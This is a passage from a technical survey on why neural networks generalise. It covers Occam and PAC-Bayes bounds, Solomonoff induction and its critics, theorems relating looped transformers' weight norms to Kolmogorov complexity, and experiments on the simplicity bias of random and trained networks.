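| Shared filters | 1.45 million | 23 million | 15 |
| Separate filter at each position | 3.42 million | 55 million | 23 |
| Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer | 256 million | 4.1 billion | 202 |

The limit depends on the square root of the description length, so shortening the description lowers the limit by a smaller factor. Tying all 24 blocks of the transformer in the earlier example makes its description 24 times shorter but lowers the limit only by a factor of 4.9. To limit the gap to 0.1, the tied network would need 10 billion independent examples and the untied one 242 billion. Words in the same document depend on each other, so in text an independent example is closer to a document than to a word.

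For some training set sizes, tying alone determines whether the limit on overfitting is informative. With a billion independent examples, the limit would be 0.32 for the tied network and 1.55 for the untied one, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. But the bound on test error also includes the training error, which tying can raise. If the tied network got an additional 40% of its training examples wrong compared with the untied one, that increase would be larger than the 0.32 its limit allows for overfitting.

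The figures above all use the crudest code, a fixed number of bits for each weight. Researchers have obtained much tighter bounds by compressing networks after training.

### The same bound for noisy weights

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, extend the argument to networks with noisy weights. Let π be a prior over networks, fixed before the data arrive, and let ρ be the distribution over networks that training produces. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, quote a version for errors between 0 and 1. For any positive number λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap under ρ is at most

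λ/(8m) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also gave the length of the bits-back message, though here it is in natural units rather than bits. A weight whose exact value hardly matters therefore adds very little to the divergence. If ρ puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is that model's description length times ln 2. At the best value of λ, the expression equals √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ), which is the Occam bound with the divergence in place of the description length.

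### What the bound leaves open

A long description doesn't imply poor generalisation. The earlier network with random weights and a last layer set to zero has a very long description, but because its answer never changes, its error on new photographs will be almost the same as its error on old ones. The bound is an upper limit on the gap between these two errors, and here it is far larger than the actual gap.

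A short description also does not imply a good fit. A program that labels every photograph "cat" takes a few bytes. Its training error on CIFAR-10 is 90%, and the bound correctly implies that its error on new CIFAR-10 photographs will be close to that.

The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise Alice could train a network that memorises its labels, then invent a code in which this network's codeword is the single bit 0. The formula would then give an incorrect limit of less than one percentage point. She can still make choices after seeing the data, provided she counts the bits needed to record them. If she tries 1,024 architectures and keeps the best, she has to add only ten bits to say which one it was.

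Finally, the new examples must come from the same source as the training examples, so the bound doesn't cover extrapolation.

### Simple in which language?

Nothing in the proof requires the models with short codewords to be ones that anybody would call simple. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19, in which only the remainder after division by 19 counts. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). The obvious candidate is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the cubic

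f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

also fits all three observations, and it gives 9.

People usually reject the cubic because cubics are too flexible. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and only 361 of the form ax + b. Picking one from the larger class takes 17 bits, compared with 8.5 for the smaller class. However, the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. In a code built around that class, the cubic takes 8.5 bits and f(x) = x takes more. The Occam bound is equally valid for both codes.

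Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like cheating, because they took the leading terms from a function designed to fit the observations. But if somebody had happened to choose that class beforehand, the theorem would have protected them from overfitting just as well, though not from a bad fit. If the truth is f(x) = x, every function in the class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because it differs from the truth by a cubic, which has at most three roots. If the truth is the cubic, the straight lines do equally badly. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't solve this problem either, because they fit some functions very badly that are easy to describe in words, such as the function that is 0 below ten and 10 from ten upwards.

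The same is true of classifiers in general. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if you take any class of yes-or-no classifiers and reverse each one's answer wherever a fixed function g is 1, the new class has the same VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. This holds however complicated g is. The guarantees depend on the size of the class, not on which functions are in it.

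Daniel Herrmann's 2020 paper on learning theory and Occam's razor is subtitled "Probably Approximately Incorrect". One way to see the difficulty is to take a code for all programs up to 1,000 bits long and swap codewords so that a few of the longest programs get the shortest codewords. The theorem would then favour those long programs, and its proof would be unchanged. A code can favour a few long programs in this way, but not long programs in general, because there are too many of them.

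*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a more modest version of Occam's razor, in which a simpler class of models is better because it has better learning guarantees. Those guarantees are relative to the chosen class, so prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity.

### An architecture as a language

Choosing an architecture amounts to choosing a language of this kind. Convolution gives short codes to shift-invariant functions, which treat every position alike, and long codes to the rest. A single convolutional filter can't detect vertical edges in the left half of a picture and horizontal edges in the right half. A larger convolutional network could, but it would need extra filters and some way to distinguish left from right.

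An engineer who isn't sure which language suits the data can allow for a few of them and add almost nothing to the length of the description in the best one. Suppose every description begins with one extra bit, 0 for a shared filter and 1 for separate ones. That adds one bit to the 432 needed for a shared 3 × 3 filter in the earlier example, or to the 442,000 needed for separate filters.

The choice of language matters more when the right one isn't on the list. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The photographs still contain the same information, and a fully connected network would learn from them just as well, as Neyshabur notes of his own network. But the nine neighbouring pixels that a convolutional filter used to cover are now scattered across the picture. To describe the function using convolution, Alice would also have to send the shuffle, which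 takes about 8,800 bits for 1,024 positions.

These 8,800 bits are an example of the constant c in the invariance theorem, the extra bits needed to translate from one language to another. They are negligible next to the 23 million bits of a whole network. But in the Occam bound with 50,000 examples, adding them to a 1,000-bit description raises the limit on the gap from 0.10 to 0.31, so the constant may make up most of the bound for a real data set, even though mathematicians can ignore it in the long run.

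A looped transformer is also a language, and it gives short codes to functions that repeat one step, such as adding two numbers digit by digit. It can perform 24 unrelated steps only if its one block is large enough to hold all of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes the dependence on architecture explicit with the prior 2^(−K(h|A)), where K(h|A) is the length of the shortest program for the model h when the architecture A is given. The resulting bound is valid for any architecture fixed in advance, so it can't by itself justify choosing one over another.

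### No free lunch

A learner can't avoid the choice by having no preference. The no-free-lunch theorems show this, and their simplest form is a counting argument. In the modulo-19 example, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value of f(0). A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19, and would still do so after seeing f at the other 18 inputs.

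This is consistent with the Occam bound. There are 19^19 functions, so describing one takes about 81 bits on average if all are equally likely. In any language, fewer than one in a trillion have a description of 40 bits or less. For nearly every function, no short description fits, so a learner restricted to short descriptions will have a high training error. The bound guarantees only that the error on new data will be about as high. Ebtekar and colleagues say that theory can rule out overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

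Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to whole problems, in reply to engineers who might justify convolution by its success on many earlier ones. If each earlier problem is an observation and the next one is unseen, equally many possible worlds are consistent with each solution to the next problem, so past success is evidence only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past.

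They make the same point about evolution with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a random function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day, the creatures are given one number, and only those whose function returns it unchanged survive. The creatures that survive the numbers 4, 8 and 11 all handle those three correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives a new number on the fourth day, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection. Selection improves the odds on new numbers only if some functions were already more common than others in the original population.

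### Solomonoff's reply

Real populations and real programmers do favour some functions, and Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to favour all computable patterns, each by an amount that depends on the length of its program. His predictor sees a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. It is a mixture of other predictors ν₁, ν₂ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to at most one:

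ξ(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x).

Here ν_i(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to the whole sequence x. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν_i(x) + log₂(1/w_i).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss in bits. If a predictor with an l-bit program has weight 2^(−l), the mixture loses at most l bits more than that predictor over a sequence of any length. Suppose a ten-bit program predicts every bit correctly with certainty. The mixture can then give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most ten times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit to its loss. If the predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's extra loss over a million predictions averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

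The Occam bound needs independent examples from a fixed source, whereas Solomonoff's bound holds for every sequence. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable predictor, so if the data come from any computable random process, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that the problem of an unknown environment is "solved for all problems of inductive type".

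No computer can run this predictor, however. Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 that this limitation is unavoidable, because every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, and a program a few lines longer than the predictor would get every bit right. But the predictor itself never gives the correct bit a probability above one half.

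### Doubts about the universal prior

Even without this problem, predictions would still depend on the choice of language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the natural prediction is another zero. But in a suitably "gruesome" language the second program is shorter, and a Solomonoff predictor based on that language will predict a one.

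Neth argues that defenders' answers to these two difficulties don't work together. On language, defenders point out that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree given enough data, because each gives some weight to everything the other gives weight to. On computability, they suggest approximations, such as cutting off the search for short programs after a fixed time. But by Putnam's construction, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. They are then not guaranteed to converge, and the same evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. Using a computable approximation therefore removes the reason for thinking that the choice of language doesn't matter.

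Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises a more basic doubt about what Occam's razor adds. The derivation of Solomonoff's bound uses only the fact that each predictor has a positive weight, not that shorter programs have larger weights. Other positive weights would change the guarantee's constants but not its form. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the usual definition by program length yields exactly the same class of priors as a mixture with any computable weights. In his view, universal reliability comes from covering every possibility.

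A partial answer is that any prior over infinitely many programs has to favour short ones in one sense. Its weights must eventually shrink, so all programs beyond some length together have very little weight. But that length could be a thousand bits or a trillion, and below it the weights can be in any order.

"Approximate Solomonoff" may be empty advice, because Sterkenburg shows that for any method that runs on a computer, someone can design a universal machine under which the method counts as an approximation. He recommends working out what bias a learning method has and which data it suits. For a network with tied blocks, that would mean asking whether the process behind the data repeats its steps, rather than whether the network is simple.

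### Measuring from what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference. They propose measuring description length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full and shorter as a compressed file. Someone with an internet connection can describe it with one download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

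They formalise this as a computer with access to a file q that contains everything the learner can consult. M^q is the Solomonoff mixture for programs that may read q. Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. Then, up to a constant,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ MI^q(p : x),

where MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which having p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. A program with the test labels stored inside it would qualify. A second theorem shows that a short program can't manufacture such information, even with the help of random numbers. On average it can add no more bits than its own length, up to a constant.

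This improves on a bound that uses the rival's length. If a rival's code includes a million random numbers unrelated to the data, the old bound allows it an enormous advantage, while the new one allows it almost none. The new measure also separates the two functions in the modulo-19 example. From our vantage point, it is easy to write a program that picks f(x) = x after one observation, but a program that picks the cubic before seeing all three observations would need the equivalent of the missing ones built in.

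Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative. M^q may predict badly, but only where no realistic alternative would do much better. The result also covers only logarithmic loss, which rewards predictions that reflect uncertainty. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, M^q is wrong every time on some sequences, even though at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. M^q is also no more computable than Solomonoff's original.

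The two sides agree on nearly all the mathematics. Solomonoff and his successors have proved that an ideal predictor can compete with every computable one, and Ebtekar and colleagues have given a reason to start from one's own language instead of looking for a neutral one. The critics have shown that the full guarantee doesn't hold for any actual program and that short descriptions have no special role in the proof. Someone who follows the advice of Ebtekar and colleagues perfectly can still predict badly if their starting information is misleading.

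The vantage point alone gives little help in choosing between tied and untied blocks, because today's programming libraries make a looped transformer and an ordinary one equally easy to write. Any large difference in description length has to come from the trained weights. Whether a shorter description of those weights goes with better predictions depends on the data and on the solution that training finds.

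## Theorems about looped networks and short programs

A network of 24 separate blocks does the same amount of work on every input, however hard. A looped network can apply its block as many times as the problem needs. If its memory can also grow, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, and its weights can hold a program. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 use this to relate the size of a looped network to the length of the shortest program for the same task.

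### A loop that runs any program

The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

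Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, constructs a looped transformer that imitates any such machine, one step per pass through the block. Each position in the transformer's input acts as one cell of the tape, and the position under the head also stores the machine's state. A pass has four parts:

1. Attention gives each cell a copy of what its neighbours hold.
2. The feed-forward part has four units for each combination of state and symbol, and those for the current combination switch on.
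3. These units write the new symbol and put the head and the new state in the right cell.
4. The network adds a blank position at the end of the tape.

A machine with ten states and four symbols has 40 combinations, so 160 units hold its table. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and none depends on the input. Other researchers had already shown that looped transformers can simulate Turing machines with weights of limited precision.

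The added positions are as necessary as the loop. A network with limited precision and a fixed number of positions has finitely many internal states, so if it runs for long enough, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle of states. The looped transformers that engineers train usually add no positions between loops and run for a limited number of loops, so they don't have the full power that the theorem describes.

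### The smallest network for a function

A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Musat stores the program in the weights of a looped network that contains such a machine, and asks how small those weights can be. He measures their size by the norm Σ|w|^p, the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a power p. With p = 2, this is the quantity penalised by weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that pulls weights towards zero.

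Let δ be the smallest positive weight allowed (in the Occam bound, the same letter stood for a probability). The November 2026 version of Musat's theorem is that, over looped transformers of every size that compute a function f,

minimum of Σ|w|^p ~ δ^p · K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows.

The theorem requires weights of fixed precision. A weight with unlimited digits could encode a program of any length while staying between 0 and 1, so its size would not limit how much information it holds. When weights can take only a few values, each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, and most of its information is in its position.

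The proof that the norm can't be smaller uses a list of the non-zero weights with their addresses. If there are 50,000 non-zero weights, they involve at most 100,000 units, because each connects at most two, and Alice can leave out the rest. That leaves 10 billion possible connections, and specifying one takes 33 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 14 bits per weight. The list therefore takes about 950,000 bits, plus a few bits per weight for the values.

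In general, listing W non-zero weights takes roughly W log₂ W bits. Adding a fixed program that reads the list and runs the network gives a program for f. K(f) therefore can't be much larger than W log₂ W, so W can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The other half of the proof constructs a network that is nearly this small. The May 2026 version of the paper used one weight per bit of the program, positive for 1 and negative for 0. A million-bit program therefore needed a million weights, which left a gap between the two halves of the proof. The same version also contained an example of a more compact encoding. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid of connections with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column can be filled in 1,000! ways, so the positions of 1,000 weights can store about 8,500 bits.

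The November version stores the program in a similar grid, with b rows and b columns, in which k of the entries equal δ and the rest are 0. The network then has to read its own weights. It keeps a row pointer r and a column pointer c, each a list of b numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Row i has a unit that computes

ReLU( W_i1·c_1 + … + W_ib·c_b + δ·r_i − δ ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column pointer picks out one entry from each row. In the row that r marks, the last two terms cancel and the unit outputs the entry. In every other row the −δ remains, so the output is 0. The column pointer moves one place per loop, and the row pointer moves each time the column pointer gets back to the start. After b² loops the network has copied the whole grid onto its tape. A universal machine, stored in a fixed number of other weights, then decodes the program and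 runs it.

### A million-bit program

The pointers and the units that operate them take up to 11b + 10 weights. The theorem holds because, as programs get longer, this overhead becomes negligible compared with k, and each entry's position encodes almost log₂ K(f) bits. Neither is true for programs of realistic length. If K(f) is a million bits, K(f)/log₂ K(f) is about 50,000, but Musat's formulas give a 2,518 × 2,518 grid with about 375,000 non-zero entries, and the overhead brings the total to 403,000 weights.

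Part of the excess comes from formulas chosen to simplify the proof. A 4,000 × 4,000 grid with 117,000 non-zero entries can also store a million bits, and it uses 161,000 weights including its reading circuit, which is close to the fewest this design allows. Storing a million bits in 50,000 non-zero entries would require the position of each entry to encode 20 bits. The grid would then have to be about 139,000 entries wide, and its reading circuit alone would need 1.5 million weights. Even for a billion-bit program, the best grid uses about 2.3 times as many weights as the theorem's limit. These counts exclude the universal machine.

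It's also hard to apply the theorem to the norm of a trained network, because the theorem concerns the smallest norm that any network for the function could have, and a trained network's norm may be much larger. In Musat's construction, every stored entry has the smallest value allowed. But if weights can be any whole number from −127 to 127, a network with W non-zero weights can have a sum of squares anywhere between W and 16,129 W. Trained networks usually have few weights that are exactly zero, so their norm mostly reflects how large the weights are.

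### Weight decay and random weights

Under the minimum description length principle, a model f adds K(f) bits to the message length, whereas a norm penalty adds an amount proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f). Musat shows how to correct for this with a penalty λΣ|w|^p, where λ is close to δ^(−p) log₂ C and C is the length of the best two-part message for the training data. The function with the lowest penalised loss then gives a two-part message, and the ratio of that message's length to C approaches one as C grows. C is unknown in practice, but a rough guess is enough because C affects λ only through its logarithm. Guessing ten million bits when the true value is one million raises the logarithm from 19.9 to 23.3.

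In this idealised setting, weight decay is a form of minimum description length. Shaw and colleagues had to design a special prior for their guarantee, whereas Musat's needs only an ordinary norm. However, Musat's guarantee applies to the best network of any size, and no program can find the smallest looped network for every function. If one could, the network's size would give a good estimate of K(f), and the proof that K is uncomputable also rules out computing such estimates. Experiments are needed to measure how close ordinary training comes to the smallest network.

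Weight decay also corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on each weight. The May version of the paper argued that, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, this prior gives outputs the same probabilities as the universal prior. The November version includes a negative result about networks that grow without limit and have weights drawn independently at random.

If the average number of non-zero weights stays bounded as the network grows, the network will almost certainly never output anything or stop, whatever its input. To do either, it needs an internal value with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered among many rarely include such a pair. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a million, the chance of one is at most 2%. If the average number grows without limit, the norm almost certainly exceeds any fixed value.

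Musat's result therefore gives no way to get the universal prior by drawing weights independently in an infinitely large network. This conclusion is less certain when the norm grows, because a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function.

### Unused weights

Lucius Bushnaq, who wrote about this question at the AI company Goodfire, thinks the architecture itself may favour short programs. He explains the intuition in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long and equally likely. If a task needs only ten bits of code and the machine ignores the other 90, one program in 1,024 performs the task. For a task that needs 20 bits, the fraction is about one in a million. Simple tasks therefore get much more probability, even though the prior is uniform over programs. In a network that simulates a computer, unused weights might have the same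 effect as the unused bits.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves part of this for a learner that starts with a uniform distribution over all weight settings within some finite range. After each label, it shifts probability towards the settings that predicted the label well. Take any one setting w* for comparison. Over N labels, the learner's expected total loss in bits is at most

C(w*, ε) + Nε + the expected total loss of w*.

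Here 2^(−C) is the fraction of all settings that match w*'s predictions on every input to within ε bits per label. Suppose one setting in 2^1,000 matches w* to within 0.001 bits per label. Over a million labels, the learner then loses at most 2,000 bits more than w*, or 0.002 bits per label. The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture, with the settings that match w* in place of a single predictor.

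Unlike the Occam bound, this result doesn't require inputs from a fixed source, so it still applies if the learner moves from ten-digit sums to fifty-digit ones. But the settings counted in C must also agree with w* on fifty-digit sums, so there may be fewer of them and C may be larger. The bound also limits only the total loss of a learner that keeps receiving correct labels. If C is 1,000 bits, nearly all of that loss could fall on the first fifty-digit sums, and a network that got no more labels after training couldn't correct its errors.

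The bound does not involve program length. Bushnaq conjectures that if a program runs on a computer with limited time and memory, the loss of a learner using a neural network should exceed the program's own loss by at most the program's length in bits, plus the overhead of simulating the computer on the network, plus Nε.

Bushnaq expects this to be false for some architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts like a uniform prior over programs. The claim might hold for networks that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. He tried to prove it for those transformers and found it harder than he expected.

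Unused weights, however, must not affect the network's output. A large negative bias can switch off an unused unit, but then the bias is constrained, and the unit's other weights can vary only as long as they don't overcome it. Unused weights and biases are therefore less free to vary than the unused bits of a program.

Musat's result on random weights doesn't refute this conjecture, because it rests on different assumptions. Bushnaq's network has a fixed size and always gives an answer, and the norm of its weights doesn't matter. Under his uniform prior, almost every weight is non-zero, and a function is simple if it leaves many weights free to vary. Musat instead counts a function as simple if some network can compute it with few non-zero weights. Musat's ideal learner finds the best network of all, while Bushnaq's averages over every setting of the weights. A commenter on *Deep learning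 is cheap Solomonoff induction* objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, is a different learning algorithm from this kind of averaging.

### Fewer weights, but not fewer bits

Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, ask whether looped or untied networks learn better from n examples when both are limited to B weights. The networks estimate an unknown function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. The data may be noisy values of the function, yes-or-no answers whose probability depends on it, or samples from a distribution it defines. The results cover feed-forward networks and transformers.

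Tian and Shen measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true and estimated distributions of the data. For noisy values, this is comparable to the mean squared error of the estimated function. They then take the average error for the hardest function of the given smoothness. With T loops and the best fit to the data, the looped network's error is at most a constant times

(log(eBT) / BT)^a + B·(log(en) + T·log(eB)) / n, where a = 2s/d.

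More loops reduce the first term, the error of the best available approximation, but increase the second, the error from choosing among a richer set of functions using limited data.

For untied networks the error is at least a constant times

(B² log(eB))^(−a).

This holds for any combination of width and depth within the budget and for any way of fitting the weights. The expression doesn't contain n, so at a fixed budget, more data can't bring the worst-case error below a certain level. The looped network can use more loops as the data grow, and its error then falls towards zero as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on that exponent. For a function of one variable with s = 1 and a million examples, n^(−2/3) is 1 in 10,000, and the recommended number of loops is about 600, up to a constant factor.

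The loop's advantage comes from how it stores information. It doesn't depend on repetition in the target functions, which are smooth but needn't contain any. Tian and Shen divide the input space into a grid of cells and describe the function in each cell by a short polynomial. They encode all the coefficients in a fixed number of real-valued weights. Repeated passes through the block decode the coefficients and evaluate the polynomials, so more loops allow a finer grid.

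The number of weights stays the same as the grid grows, but the weights need more digits. Tian and Shen's bound on the complexity of the looped networks, roughly the number of bits needed to specify one to a given accuracy, grows in proportion to T. If each weight had only 16 bits, a looped network with B weights and a given number of loops could compute at most 2^(16B) functions. That is too few to approximate every smooth function arbitrarily well, so its worst-case error would also stay above some positive level. Looping reduces the number of weights here, but the theorem doesn't show that it reduces the number of bits. Musat assumes fixed precision, which rules out storing information in extra digits.

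The comparison also matches the networks on parameters but not on compute. An untied network with T blocks of the same size could do anything the looped network can by giving every block the same weights, but it would exceed the parameter budget. Letting the budget grow with the amount of data, n, removes the fixed barrier. To reach the best rate, an untied network's budget must grow at least as fast as n^(d/(4s+2d)), up to logarithmic factors, and even that may not be enough. With one variable and s = 1, this is n^(1/6), so 64 times as much data calls for at least twice as many weights.

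### Which results need the loop

A list of weights and addresses can describe any network, so an untied network with few non-zero weights also has a short description, and the Occam bound applies to it. With the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, the limit on the gap falls below 1 for networks with fewer than about 6,000 non-zero weights, if each is 1 or −1. Neyshabur's convolutional network has more than 200 times as many weights. Bushnaq's bound doesn't require a loop either, although his conjecture requires an architecture that can simulate a computer.

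A network does need the loop to store a program in its weights and run it. In Musat's construction for a million-bit program, reading the 2,518 × 2,518 grid takes 6.3 million passes. If every pass had its own copy of the weights, the network would have about 2.6 trillion weights instead of 403,000. A better untied design could avoid most of these copies, but some short programs run for billions of steps, and the size of an untied network limits how much computation it can do.

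Circuit size is a more natural measure of complexity for untied networks. A circuit is built from simple gates such as AND and OR, and uses each gate once per input. In 2025, Arthur Jacot proved a theorem relating circuit size to the weights of ResNets, in which each block adds its output to its input. According to Musat, the theorem relates a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values to the number of gates in a circuit that approximates the function the network computes. The match is looser than in Musat's theorem, and the weights are real numbers.

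Doubling the number of digits in an addition doubles its complexity as measured by circuit size, but barely changes it as measured by program length. A standard circuit for adding binary numbers uses about five gates per digit, so it needs about 160 gates for 32-digit numbers and 320 for 64-digit numbers. A program that repeats the same step for each digit has the same length in both cases, apart from the few bits needed to state the number of digits.

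Sharing weights across positions isn't enough to get this advantage. Musat points out that a convolution with a filter of fixed size can hold only a fixed number of program bits. The loop can also be outside the network. When a transformer with 24 different blocks writes a long answer, it applies the whole stack again for each new word, using the text so far as a growing memory. Bushnaq counts transformers used this way among the architectures that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. The universality results are a reason to reuse the stack, but they don't require the 24 blocks inside it to be identical.

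## Experiments on whether training finds short solutions

Musat's theorem describes the smallest looped network that computes a function, but training may never find that network. Whether training ends at a short solution depends on how common short solutions are among all possible weight settings and on which settings gradient descent leads to.

### Functions from random weights

The simplest experiments involve no training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

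Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7 r). The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the rarest a probability about 39 powers of ten lower, but ten billion draws can test it only for the most common functions.

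To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits, in a fixed order, and used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods that includes gzip. It gives a low value to strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. All the common functions had low complexity, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

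Here K̃ is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a simple function may still be rare. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean formula for a function gave similar results, and the choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference.

### Weakening the preference

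That last result creates a difficulty, because if nobody can change the preference for simple functions, it's hard to show that this preference, and not some other property of the network, makes trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to change it. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and varied the spread of the random weights. With a large spread, the networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

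Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the chaotic network, which had the largest spread, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The network still produced mostly complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what happened in the network with the smaller spread. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

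Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the network with the smaller spread made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

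They could also predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. The prediction multiplies the share of random networks at each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m random examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits ten examples about 35% of the time and 50 examples about 0.5% of the time. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks, which suggests that training finds each fitting function roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce it.

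On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger spread again led to more errors. Adding layers also led to more errors; it pushes a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Repeating a layer design more often can therefore weaken the preference for simple functions. These networks were fully connected, with separate weights in every layer, so the experiments don't show whether a looped network would have a stronger or weaker preference.

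Sterkenburg objects to treating the measured preference as objective simplicity, because any actual predictor corresponds to some computable code, not to Kolmogorov complexity. The objection is especially strong for functions this small, where the constant in the invariance theorem isn't negligible. Listing the 128 inputs in a different order can change a function's Lempel–Ziv complexity, and specifying an arbitrary order takes about 716 bits, while specifying any function here takes at most 128.

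### What gradient descent adds

If training only picked a typical network from among those that fit the data, guessing weights at random could replace it, given enough time. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), using small image networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. Guessing would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for estimating how many states of a system have a given property. It changes the weights at random, but is less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already reached often. Some runs still took more than three weeks.

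The table compares two test accuracies for the basic network, which has 75,958 weights. One is the most common accuracy among random networks that fit every training example, and the other is the accuracy after gradient descent.

| Data set | Training examples | Random networks | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
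| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random networks did much better than the 10% expected from guessing labels, so the architecture favours functions that generalise. Gradient descent did better still, though its lead in percentage points generally shrinks as the data grow, as Pakman and colleagues emphasise. On MNIST, however, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

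This partly conflicts with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between training and random sampling. They allow for training to have smaller effects than the architecture, but here, with 30 examples, the two effects are about equally large. Networks with weights of 1 and −1 need a special training method, so the gap may differ in ordinary networks.

### Pushing a perfect network off its solution

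The experiments so far concern functions on a fixed set of inputs. A language such as "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's" has infinitely many strings, and a network that has learned the rule should handle all of them. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks on such languages by minimising a two-part description length.

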